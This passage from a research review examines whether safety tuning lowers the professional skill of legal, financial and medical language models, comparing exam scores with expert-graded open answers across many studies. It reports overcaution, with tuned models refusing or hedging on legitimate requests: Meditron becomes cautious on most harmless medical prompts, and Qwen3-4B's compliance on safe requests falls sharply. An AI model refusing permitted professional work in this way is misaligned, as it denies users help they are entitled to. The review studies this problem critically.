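Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between scores on the exam-style problems and scores on the requests for advice is 0.90. Four legal models scored far below the rest on both parts, and without them the correlation falls to 0.78. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by four points on the exam-style problems but trailed it by 14 on the requests for advice. Some of the difference between exam performance and practical performance therefore comes from the kind of problem, and that part would remain even if the exam had no answer options.

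Chen and colleagues suggest that requests for advice are harder because users provide longer and more varied context. Length is a doubtful explanation, since the requests are on average about a fifth shorter than the exam-style problems. The requests also have more than twice as many criteria per task, about 22 compared with ten, so a good answer has to address more points.

The results for legal specialists are hard to interpret. LegalOne-8B beat several much larger general models, including GPT-5.2, but several of the people who built *LEXRUBRIC* also developed LegalOne. The two SaulLM models came last, which is unsurprising because their developers trained them mainly for legal systems outside China. *LEXRUBRIC* didn't test any of the five legal models against the general model it was built from, so the results can't show what legal training added or removed.

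One group of criteria covers ethics and safety, such as avoiding unlawful or overconfident advice. It includes 489 of the 10,601 criteria for advice requests, but only 11 of the 1,736 for exam-style problems. Like the medical rubrics, these criteria mix safety with skill, but the overlap is small, and a developer can remove it by leaving out that group.

### The writing phase of the Brazilian bar exam

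Brazil's bar exam tests law graduates in both formats. Candidates answer 80 multiple-choice questions, then write a legal document and answer four shorter questions in one area of law. They must work out themselves whether the case calls for a lawsuit, an appeal or something else, and they get no points for merely citing a statute. The passing score for the written phase is six out of ten.

Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, gave four models 21 of these written exams and had OpenAI's o1 grade them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.93 and passed all 21. GPT-4o averaged 6.87 and passed 18, Sabiá-3 averaged 6.55 and passed 16, and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.21 and passed five. These models are now old. The study shows that a model can write well enough to pass, at least by o1's marking. It didn't include the multiple-choice phase, so it can't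 show whether the same models would rank differently there.

The number of passes also depends heavily on the grader. Pires and colleagues had o1 mark three exams that were written by people and already graded by human examiners. It gave 9.8 to an exam the examiners had scored 10, 8.15 to one they had also scored 8.15, and 7.5 to one they had scored 6.1. If o1 is similarly generous to other borderline work, human examiners would fail some of the GPT-4o and Sabiá-3 exams that it passed. The examiners had passed all three of the human exams, so the check doesn't show how o1 grades failing answers.

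### Analyst exams and keyed answers in finance

Finance exams mostly test knowledge of definitions, rules and calculations. *CFinBench* (2024), a Chinese example, has 99,100 single-choice, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions on financial theory, professional qualifications, practice and law. Such questions can show whether a model knows how to calculate an operating margin, but not whether it would notice that a company's margin looks healthy only because of a one-off sale.

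FinanceBench, released in 2023, is closer to an analyst's work because a model has to answer questions about American companies from their public filings. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) reports that it has 10,231 questions, of which only 150 are public. *Bad Genius* (2026) says each question comes with a reference answer, a justification and the pages that contain the evidence. Some questions ask for a figure or ratio from the accounts, some are ones an analyst might ask about any company, and annotators wrote others for a particular company.

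Some financial questions are easier to grade against an answer key than others. *AgenticRAG* (2026) notes that questions about figures and ratios have a single unambiguous answer, whereas generic analyst questions can require deeper reasoning, such as explaining why margins changed. A reply could name the right cause but explain it badly, so whether it counts as correct depends on how strict the grader is.

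Most of the public questions need little judgment. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted 141 of them by difficulty. Of these, 53 asked for a single figure and 47 for a complex calculation. Only nine asked the model to calculate a measure and judge whether it was healthy, and two asked for the main causes of a change. If safety tuning made a model refuse all 11 of the questions in these last two groups, its score would fall by less than eight points. If it refused only a third of them, the loss would be under three points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The repaired finance model's loss of 1.3 points, mentioned at the start, would be two answers out of the 150 public questions.

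Early FinanceBench results are a poor guide to how difficult the benchmark is for current models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in 2023, GPT-4 Turbo with a retrieval system answered 81% of questions incorrectly or refused to answer them.

A test with an answer key can still be hard. For the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), experts from banks, hedge funds and startups wrote 537 research questions that draw on multiple financial documents, each with a reference answer. Low scores on such a test may reflect the difficulty of the research and be a poor measure of the quality of a model's written advice.

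### Expert rubrics for law and finance

*PRBench* has 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks. Of its 182 contributors, those in law had law degrees, and those in finance had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst (CFA) qualification or at least six years' experience. They based the tasks on their own work and their clients' questions, and wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task, 19,356 in total. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns.

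The best scores on the full test were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hard subsets, they were 0.39 and 0.37, with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in the lead. Akyürek and colleagues chose the hard tasks because the tested models had the lowest average scores on them, which partly guaranteed low results. With web search, o3 reached 0.40 on the hard legal tasks, but several other models did worse with search because they relied on what they found instead of writing a coherent answer. These results are from 2025, and newer models had consistently done better than older ones on the test, so today's models would probably score higher.

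The types of failure are more useful to a developer than the totals. Models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical guidance. They more often made inaccurate legal or financial judgments, left out steps in their reasoning, or reached a correct conclusion without showing how. Such a conclusion would earn full marks against an answer key, but an accountant or a court may need to check every step.

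Models with similar totals can also have very different weaknesses. On a group of legal criteria on corporate and international tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. Safety tuning could cause a similarly narrow loss, for example if a model learned to treat all tax planning as suspected evasion, and the average over 12 legal topics might hardly change.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) sets longer assignments. Its 80 tasks are split equally between finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, and each requires the kind of multi-page report that a professional might request from a junior colleague. One finance task is to write an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raised money on capital markets and whether other causes could copy its approach. GPT-5 scored 65.9% overall and 63.7% in finance. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, almost matched GPT-5 in physics (49.1%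 against 49.3%) but scored 18 points lower in finance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models may have concentrated on mathematics and coding tests, which resemble physics problems more than financial analysis. This explanation is untested, but the gap matters because many specialist models start from open-weight ones. Scores on calculation problems could make an open-weight model look like a better starting point for a specialist financial model than it is.

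The automated grader was also less reliable in finance, where its macro-F1 against the experts' verdicts was 72.2%, than in physics, where it was 89.5%. Small changes in finance scores therefore need more checking by people.

### What each comparison changes

A difference between two scores is easiest to explain when the tests differ in a single way, and only one of the legal and financial comparisons comes close to that.

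| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| *LEXam* with 4 to 32 options | Models, questions and statements | Number of options |
| *LEXam* multiple-choice and open questions | Law school | Questions, subject mix, answer format and scoring |
| *LEXRUBRIC* exam-style problems and requests for advice | Models, open format and grader | Type of problem and number of criteria |
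| FinanceBench and *PRBench* or *ProfBench* | Broad subject | Tasks, difficulty, answer format and scoring |

The gap between a high exam score and 0.39 on *PRBench*'s hard finance tasks does not isolate the effect of removing answer options, because the tasks are also harder, the rubrics subtract points for errors, and the researchers selected the tasks on which models did badly.

The legal results are fairly similar to the medical ones. Exam scores separate strong models from weak ones, but they are less reliable for choosing between models of similar ability. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had weak open-ended results in *Medmarks*, may show the same pattern in law. It scored 55.4 on *LEXam*'s open questions, well below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.4. Answer length or style could explain this gap as easily as weaker legal reasoning. In finance, there is too little evidence to say whether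 exam and open-ended rankings agree, because these studies didn't give the same set of models both an analyst exam and an expert-marked task.

None of these studies tested a model before and after safety tuning. *LEXam* would make such a test fairly easy, since it already includes both kinds of question and a grader that its creators have checked against lawyers.

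## Safety-tuning experiments that measure skill by exam or answer key

Since at least 2023, researchers have compared models before and after safety tuning, mostly with multiple-choice exams. The first results came from GPT-4, a general-purpose model, and at first sight they conflict.

### GPT-4 before and after human-feedback training

OpenAI trained a base version of GPT-4 to predict text, then used human feedback to teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two versions on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, so OpenAI concluded that the feedback training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

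That average combines 13 gains and 15 losses. Some look large, such as a gain of 13.4 points in school chemistry and a loss of 13.3 points in microeconomics. But the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so that loss was four correct answers. The only medical exam, a self-assessment for doctors, was by far the longest, with 1,080 questions. Its score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, a loss of about 35 correct answers.

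Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, compared the base GPT-4 model with the released one on medicine alone. They divided practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and four public question collections into 18 sets. They tested both models on each set twice, once with five sample questions and answers in the prompt and once without. The base model did better in 34 of the 36 comparisons. On average, the released model scored 3.7 points lower without the samples and 2.5 points lower with them.

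On the licensing exams alone, the samples reduced the gap from 4.1 points to 1.5, so some of the gap seems to come from how the released model handles a question without samples rather than from lost medical knowledge. Refusals can't explain the gap, because Nori and colleagues raised the probabilities of the option letters so that the model would produce only valid answers. This method would also have hidden any rise in refusals.

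The two studies' results for medicine are closer than their averages suggest, although OpenAI let the model write an explanation before choosing an answer and Nori and colleagues asked for the answer letter immediately. Neither study isolates the effect of safety tuning, since the same training also taught GPT-4 to follow instructions. OpenAI didn't compare the versions before and after this training on free-response questions because its prompts probably favoured a model that follows instructions. A developer can compare open-ended answers fairly only if the model already behaves like an assistant before safety tuning.

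### Tuning a model on professional codes of conduct

Wu and colleagues rewrote the professional codes for doctors, lawyers and investment professionals as instructions to a model. They then compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant, to obey them. In both, a stronger model writes requests that break the codes. In one of the two, ordinary supervised tuning, the stronger model also writes the safe replies.

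In their own method, PolicyAlign, the assistant writes its own replies. A second copy of the assistant, the "teacher", can read the code and supplies a target for each token:

*loss = sum over the reply's tokens of KL(assistant's next-token probabilities ‖ teacher's next-token probabilities)*

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities departs from the second. It is zero wherever the two copies agree, so training should mainly change the assistant where knowing the code would change its reply. Wu and colleagues also discard requests for which the code makes little difference. They score each request by comparing two replies, both judged by the probabilities of the assistant, which can't see the code:

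*sensitivity = average log-probability per token of the assistant's own reply − average log-probability per token of the teacher's reply*

A high value means the assistant strongly prefers its usual reply to the one the code calls for. Training uses the requests with the highest values.

| Measure | Before tuning | Supervised tuning | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 42.00% | 35.33% | 42.00% |
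| Compliance with legitimate finance requests | 99.94% | 85.63% | 99.32% |
| MedQA | 58.92% | 45.95% | 57.27% |

PolicyAlign also made the assistant much safer. On a five-point scale where 1 is harmless, its average harmfulness fell from 4.294 to 2.212 on a set of financial requests, from 3.942 to 2.083 on a legal set, and from 1.753 to 1.100 on a medical set. In law, the tuned assistant complied with 98.5% of legitimate requests and scored 42.00% on *LEXam*'s four-choice questions. Wu and colleagues report that PolicyAlign did not degrade legal skill and made the assistant safer than supervised tuning did. Safety tuning therefore need not cause large skill losses.

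### What caused the fall in finance?

On FinanceBench's 150 public questions, the scores before and after supervised tuning correspond to 63 and 53 right answers. This net loss of ten answers may be due to chance. By the standard-error formula given earlier, it would fall outside the 95% range for chance only if no more than about 26 answers flipped between right and wrong.

If the loss is real, refusals alone could explain it. The assistant writes its own answers to FinanceBench, and GPT-4o judges whether they are correct, so a refusal earns nothing. Suppose supervised tuning destroyed no financial knowledge, but the assistant became as reluctant to answer FinanceBench questions as it did to answer other legitimate finance requests. Its expected score would be:

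*42.00% × 85.63 / 99.94 = 36.0%*

That is within one answer of the actual 35.33%. The match may be a coincidence, since questions about company accounts sound less suspicious than many of the requests in a safety test. A developer could check by counting the refusals among the ten or more answers that changed from right to wrong. If the model is refusing too often, it needs examples of legitimate requests, but if it can no longer calculate a margin, it needs more financial training.

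### Is the MedQA figure right?

The fall on MedQA is much larger, but the tuned model's score of 45.95% may be a copying error. Wu and colleagues report exactly the same score from a separate experiment on general safety, in which they tuned the same assistant on a different policy and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The match could also be chance.

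A score of 45.95% on MedQA's usual test set of 1,273 questions would mean 585 right answers. Only about one in eight two-decimal percentages matches a whole number of right answers out of 1,273, so a miscopied score would probably not match one. The other two MedQA scores also match whole numbers, 750 and 729. The 45.95% score could therefore be genuine, but this check can't rule out an error.

If the MedQA result is genuine, the assistant answered 165 fewer questions correctly after supervised tuning, far too many to be chance. It answered 21 fewer correctly after PolicyAlign, which could easily be noise if more than about 115 answers changed between right and wrong. Even without the MedQA result, the general-safety experiment is good evidence that an exam can detect damage from tuning, because the same assistant scored 51.70% before supervised tuning on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000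 questions.

### General abilities and refusals

Wu and colleagues ran the general-safety experiment on four models. They used MATH500, a set of competition problems with definite answers, and XSTest, which contains safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones, as well as MMLU-Pro. The table shows each model before and after supervised tuning.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | Compliance with safe requests |
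|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.07% → 28.22% | 19.4% → 13.8% | 92.0% → 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.70% → 45.95% | 53.4% → 40.4% | 94.4% → 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 59.28% → 53.24% | 58.2% → 50.6% | 96.4% → 80.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.29% → 65.88% | 72.8% → 70.8% | 94.8% → 67.2% |

Supervised tuning lowered MMLU-Pro and MATH500 scores for every model. On GPQA-Diamond, a small set of graduate-level science questions, scores changed by at most 2.5 points and rose in one case, so a developer who used only that test might have missed the decline.

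PolicyAlign did far less damage than supervised tuning. It left the first three models within half a point of their original MMLU-Pro scores and within a point on MATH500, and Qwen3-4B gained two points on each. Compliance with safe requests still fell by two to seven points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Wu and colleagues also tested three reinforcement-learning methods, which reward the model for safer replies. These left its MMLU-Pro score between 48.37% and 50.86%, so exam scores can be used to distinguish gentler methods from harsher ones. PolicyAlign was also safer than supervised tuning, the harshest method. It reduced the average success rate of harmful requests and attacks from 31.52% to 6.95%, compared with 8.03% for supervised tuning.

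The size of a model's exam loss was evidently a poor guide to how much more it refused. After supervised tuning, Qwen3-4B lost only 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro, the smallest loss of the four models, but its compliance with safe requests fell by 27.6 points, the largest drop. A developer who checked only the exam would have approved a model that now failed to comply fully with about a third of the safe requests on XSTest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the smallest drop in compliance but lost almost six points on the exam.

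Another comparison separates refusal from lost knowledge more clearly. Wu and colleagues put the safety policy in the prompt instead of training the models on it, so the weights didn't change and the models couldn't have lost any knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's compliance with safe requests fell from 92.0% to 68.8%, while its MMLU-Pro score rose from 31.07% to 32.21%. Qwen3-4B's compliance fell from 94.8% to 71.2%, while its MMLU-Pro score rose from 66.29% to 68.41%. These are general tests, but a medical exam with equally innocuous questions would probably also fail to show the drop in compliance.

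### Safety tuning of specialist models

The models discussed so far were all general-purpose. In *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tuned three specialist medical models: Medalpaca-7b, Medalpaca-13b and Meditron-7b. As far as the researchers knew, none had previously undergone safety training.

Han and colleagues used language models to help write harmful medical requests, such as one for help creating a fake medical degree, and GPT-4 wrote a refusal with a short explanation for each. They tuned each specialist on 900 of these examples, on 900 general safety examples, or on both sets. Every version complied less with harmful requests, and the combined set worked best. Medical safety examples also improved general safety, and vice versa.

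They then tested medical skill on 1,273 questions from MedQA, 4,183 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 1,871 from the medical parts of MMLU, and reported that tuning preserved performance. Together, these exams are large enough to detect small losses of knowledge. If 10% of the 7,827 answers changed between right and wrong, the 95% margin for the change in overall accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points. With the same share of changed answers, FinanceBench's margin would be about five points.

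Han and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used supervised tuning on safe replies, but only Wu and colleagues report serious losses. The intensity of training may partly explain the difference. Wu and colleagues trained for 100 steps of 128 examples each, or 12,800 examples counting repeats, while Han and colleagues tuned their medical specialists on a set of 900 to 1,800. The models and the safe replies also differed, so separating these causes would take a new experiment that tunes one specialist on several amounts of safety data.

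The medical specialists could also have become worse in ways that would lower neither their safety scores nor their exam scores. The safety test contains only harmful questions and gives a full refusal the best score, so a specialist that refused every patient would look perfectly safe. If the exam scores came from option probabilities, it might also appear to have lost no skill. Checking for this requires legitimate medical requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and other researchers have since run such tests.

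### A repair that barely touches exam questions

Chhabra and colleagues tested their weight-editing repair, SPECTRA, on five specialist models. The medical Llama model's two exam scores didn't change, and a medical Gemma model's stayed at 95.5% on PubMedQA and 52.5% on MedMCQA. Answers that went from right to wrong could have been offset by others that went from wrong to right, but this is unlikely to have happened exactly for all four scores, so the edit probably changed very few answers.

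Chhabra and colleagues designed the edit to push the model towards refusal in proportion to how strongly a request activates patterns associated with harmful prompts. The push should be close to zero for a plainly harmless request, so damage is very unlikely to appear in answers to questions about clinical trials. It is more likely to appear when a legitimate question sounds harmful, such as when a nurse asks how much insulin would be fatal. Chhabra and colleagues checked for false refusals using 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which would include few questions of this kind.

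Two tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, measured the legal model's skill. On Abercrombie, which asks how distinctive a trademark is, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 29.4%. On Hearsay, which asks whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay, it fell from 65.2% to 63.0%. The model had little measurable skill to lose on either task. Random guessing would score about 50% on Hearsay and about 20% on Abercrombie, which has five categories, so even a repair that wiped out the model's legal knowledge would lower its Abercrombie score by only about eight points.

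In finance, the Llama model's FinanceBench score rose by five answers, from 66.7% to 70.0%, while the Gemma model's fell by two answers. Neither change shows that the repair affected financial skill.

### What the studies counted as professional skill

| Study | Model before the change | Measure of professional skill | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 base model | One multiple-choice medical exam among 28 exams | −3.2 points |
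| Nori and colleagues | GPT-4 base model | Medical licensing papers and public exam questions | −3.7 points on average without samples, −2.5 with them |
| Wu and colleagues, medicine | General assistant | MedQA and MedMCQA, both multiple-choice | MedQA: −13.0 with supervised tuning, −1.65 with PolicyAlign |
| Wu and colleagues, law | General assistant | Four-choice questions from *LEXam* | No degradation reported with PolicyAlign |
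| Wu and colleagues, finance | General assistant | FinanceBench, keyed answers marked by GPT-4o | −6.7 with supervised tuning, none with PolicyAlign |
| Han and colleagues | Three medical specialists | MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and medical MMLU | Performance preserved |
| Chhabra and colleagues, medicine | Two medical specialists | PubMedQA and MedMCQA | None |
| Chhabra and colleagues, law | One legal specialist | Two classification tasks from LegalBench | +1.0 and −2.2 |
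| Chhabra and colleagues, finance | Two financial specialists | FinanceBench | +3.3 and −1.3 |

FinanceBench is the only measure in the table that requires the model to write an answer instead of choosing from a fixed set. Practitioners did not judge professional advice before and after tuning in any of the five studies.

Exams can detect damage from safety tuning. Scores fell clearly after heavy supervised tuning, and they differed between that method and gentler ones. A large drop is a good reason to reject a tuned model, or at least to find out whether refusals caused it.

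A stable score on the large medical exams is good evidence that the model can still pick the right option about as often as before, but it provides little evidence about omissions, hedging or refusals. FinanceBench can detect refusals, but only for the kinds of question it contains.

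## Safety-tuning experiments that measure skill by open answers

Refusals, hedging and omissions appear in a model's written replies, so researchers who examine those replies can find losses that an exam would miss. Their results differ widely, probably in part because they trained their models for safety in different ways.

### A medical model that became cautious about harmless questions

In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) tuned Meditron-8B, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, and three general models. They used CARES, a collection of more than 18,000 synthetic medical requests at four levels of harm. For example, a harmless request is for the factors doctors consider when referring a patient to a specialist, and a moderately harmful one is for ways to falsify patient records to justify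 prescriptions.

In each tuning cycle, the model answers the training prompts, and a judge, initially the model itself, labels each reply "accept", "caution" or "refuse". Two kinds of preference training then each produce a model more likely to give the desired type of reply, and the better one enters the next cycle. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the replies as an outside check, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' on a sample of 200.

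The safety score gives each reply between 0 and 1 point. Accepting a harmless request earns the full point, as does refusing a harmful one. A cautious reply earns full credit if the request is mildly harmful, half if it is moderately harmful, and nothing if it is severely harmful or harmless. A separate measure covers only the harmless requests:

*error refusal rate = harmless requests that get a cautious reply or a refusal / all harmless requests*

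After one cycle, Meditron's safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but its error refusal rate rose from 0.17 to 0.79. The rate's name is misleading because a cautious reply may still answer the question, so Meditron did not necessarily turn away four in five harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (2024), the over-refusal test that Nghiem and colleagues cite for the measure, calls refusal "a false binary", since a model can respond usefully without giving the harmful answer.

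The safety score is also less impressive than it looks. About 78% of the CARES test prompts are harmful, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.78. To choose between models, Nghiem and colleagues combined the two measures:

*overall score = 0.6 × safety score + 0.4 × (1 − error refusal rate)*

By this formula, one cycle made Meditron worse, with its overall score falling from 0.67 to 0.57.

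The three general models changed much less. The safety score rose from 0.62 to 0.67 for Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.63 to 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.56 to 0.60 for Mistral-7B. Mistral's error refusal rate rose from 0.17 to 0.23. On a separate set of validation prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was about 0.2 after one cycle, compared with about 0.8 for Meditron. Medical training may have made Meditron more likely to become overcautious, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only one specialist model and each model had learned from its own judgments.

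The choice of judge mattered a great deal. Nghiem and colleagues repeated the tuning of Meditron with Llama-3.2-3B as the judge, and again with a version of it that they had trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini. For each judge, the table shows the model they selected from five cycles. The scores before tuning come from the test prompts and the others from the validation prompts.

| Judge during Meditron's tuning | Safety score | Error refusal rate | Overall score | Error refusal rate according to the training judge |
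|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.67 | – |
| Meditron itself | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

With plain Llama-3.2-3B as the judge, Meditron became clearly safer and hardly more cautious about harmless requests, so the extreme overcaution was avoidable. The error refusal rate was 9% when graded by the imitation judge but 46% when graded by GPT-4o-mini, which shows the risk for developers of relying on one automated grader.

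Nghiem and colleagues didn't run a medical exam, so their results can't show whether Meditron's exam accuracy changed too. They also didn't grade the medical quality of the replies.

### Mixing safety data into medical training

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, measured the quality of open answers. They started from about 100,000 patient questions from a health website, with the doctors' replies. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 27.68% of these replies as relatively safe. One reply that it did not rate as relatively safe was to a patient with pain and a swollen neck after a partial root canal, who asked whether to fly the next day and go diving. The doctor prescribed an antibiotic and painkillers with exact doses and saw no need to postpone the trip.

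GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 replies to make them safer while keeping accurate and useful information. Five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten replies in three rounds. Shi and colleagues mixed the other 20,000 with 5,000 of the original high-risk replies and tested whether their method could identify the examples worth training on.

The method gives every example in the pool a weight and adjusts the weights so that a model trained on the weighted pool also assigns high probability to the clinician-approved replies. An added penalty keeps the weight from concentrating on a few examples. SEAL, an earlier method without this penalty, put 42% of the total weight on the top 5% of examples in a general dataset, which left the ranking of the rest unreliable. With the penalty, the top 5% received 13%.

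Shi and colleagues kept the best 80% of the pool and trained two general chat models on it. They measured skill with HealthBench, using GPT-4 to apply the physicians' rubrics. For safety, they used the 466 patient questions in PatientSafetyBench and measured the share of replies that an automated judge considered safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.04% on HealthBench and 69.31% for safety, compared with 15.10% and 57.30% when trained on the whole pool. Qwen3-8B improved by 1.0 point on HealthBench and 5.8 points in safety. Removing bad medical advice from the training data can evidently improve both measures.

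A second experiment varied the balance between safety data and ordinary medical data. The safety data were the clinician-approved replies plus the selected examples, and the ordinary data were 50,000 unscreened replies from the website:

*training loss = ρ × average loss on safety data + (1 − ρ) × average loss on ordinary medical data*

At ρ = 0 the model sees no safety data, and at ρ = 1 it sees nothing else.

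| Safety weight ρ | Llama: HealthBench | Llama: safe replies | Qwen: HealthBench | Qwen: safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9% | 38.0% | 33.5% | 69.7% |
| 0.25 | 20.5% | 42.7% | 33.9% | 71.9% |
| 0.5 | 21.3% | 55.6% | 34.2% | 78.5% |
| 0.75 | 20.1% | 64.2% | 33.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 74.7% | 33.0% | 86.3% |

Skill and safety rise together up to a weight of 0.5. Beyond that, Shi and colleagues see a growing but small loss of capability. Llama loses 1.5 points on HealthBench while gaining 19 in safety, and Qwen loses 1.2 while gaining almost eight. They used a single random seed, so another training run might shift a HealthBench score by a similar amount. Both models lost points, which makes a real trade-off more likely, though it would still be mild.

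The most likely reason for the small loss of skill is that the safety data consist of medical answers. Even at ρ = 1, the model is still learning to answer patients' questions from replies that clinicians or a strong model have improved. A set of short refusals would teach it much less medicine.

HealthBench may also understate the loss, because its rubrics reward some safe behaviour as well as skill.

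In this study, GPT-4 alone judged skill, using the HealthBench rubrics. Clinicians reviewed training data and labelled 480 PatientSafetyBench replies as safe or unsafe without knowing which model had written them. The automated safety judge agreed with the clinicians on 88.8% of replies, with a kappa of 0.73.

Each model was trained from the general chat version on medical and safety data at the same time, so the experiment also doesn't compare models before and after safety tuning. Because the total amount of training was fixed, more safety data meant less ordinary medical data, and either change could have lowered the HealthBench score.

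### Refusal training and safe completions

OpenAI has compared two ways of teaching the same model to be safe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe conventional refusal training as a binary decision, in which the model either complies fully or refuses. Their alternative, safe completion, rewards the model for giving as much help as the safety policy permits. In the reinforcement-learning stage, each reply earns:

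*reward = helpfulness × safety*

The helpfulness and safety scores both range from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that withholds the dangerous details and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore favors the third kind of reply.

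Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, changing only the type of safety training. Three to five human reviewers then compared the versions' replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them innocent. The reviewers saw each pair in random order and didn't know which version had written which reply. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained replies. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties.

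Automated graders found that helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a hard refusal gets the lowest mark and a reply with safety advice gets a higher one. The gain on benign prompts was small but statistically significant. Benign prompts are more relevant to a doctor's or lawyer's ordinary work, so safe completion might recover less professional skill than the overall figures suggest. It should help most with legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as the nurse's question about a fatal dose of insulin.

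This is good evidence that models with similar safety can differ a lot in usefulness. But it concerns a general model, and the reviewers had a strong record on knowledge-work tasks rather than expertise in a particular profession. Both versions had undergone safety training, so comparing them can't show how much skill the model lost under either method.

### The nearest studies to a direct test

A direct test would give one specialist model the same exam before and after safety tuning. Practitioners would also grade its open answers from both stages without knowing which stage each answer came from. A brief search of medical papers found no study that did all of this. The search didn't cover law or finance.

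In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) came close to such an experiment. They first trained Qwen3-32B on about 320,000 Chinese medical exam questions with worked reasoning, and on examples about safety and ethics. They then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 adversarial medical requests, with a reward for following medical ethics and a required format. Average exam accuracy was 77.7% for the original model, 78.3% after the first stage and 79.6% after the second. Scores rose on seven of the eight exam sets in the second stage, while the average harmfulness rating on MedSafetyBench fell from 1.18 to 1.10.

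Safety training therefore came with a small gain in exam accuracy, although the format requirement may have contributed. Ding and colleagues also ran a blinded expert study, in which two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist rated replies to 30 cases with medication risks such as wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations. The final model matched junior doctors on correctness and beat them on medication safety, consistency with guidelines and usefulness. But the panel didn't rate the model from before the second stage, whose replies to the same 30 cases would have allowed a small direct test of that stage's effect.

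Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, combined exams with blinded clinician ratings for several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Their method uses a graph of about 847,000 medical entities, including drugs, diseases and clinical findings. The model writes eight replies to a question, and a scoring program checks each one against the graph:

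*score = physiological safety × plausibility × (1 − severity of the worst drug interaction)*

Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1, so a dangerous drug combination pulls the whole score towards zero even if the rest of the reply is sensible. Training then makes the better replies more likely, and the process repeats with new replies.

Five clinicians checked replies produced with six methods for physiologically impossible statements. They found such statements in 5.1% of replies from the new method and 14.1% of replies from ORPO, an ordinary form of preference training that used 5,000 human preferences. The new method also did better on a rule-based safety check that was not used in its training.

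This shows that one kind of safety training can produce fewer medical errors than another. It is weak evidence about omissions, because a reply could contain no impossible statements and still leave out the dose or the follow-up date. One feature worth copying from the study's own safety benchmark is that its scenarios call for a recommendation, so a model that declines to give one gets no credit for safety.

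| Study | What the comparison varies | Exam | Assessment of open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues | Meditron before and after safety tuning | None | GPT-4o-mini labels caution and refusal |
| Shi and colleagues | Share of safety data in medical training | None | GPT-4 applies physicians' rubrics |
| Yuan and colleagues | Type of safety training for a general model | None | Non-specialist reviewers compare replies |
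| Ding and colleagues | Stages of medical and safety training | Eight Chinese exam sets | Clinicians and a pharmacist rate only the final model |
| Abdullah and colleagues | Methods of aligning a clinical model | Medical question sets | Clinicians look for impossible statements |

### When is caution a loss of skill?

One objection to counting caution as damage is that a cautious answer may be better professional practice. The root canal reply is an example. Its author recommended specific drugs without asking about allergies or other medicines, and made too little of the swollen neck. A tuned model that withheld the prescription and told the patient to get the swelling examined before flying would give better care.

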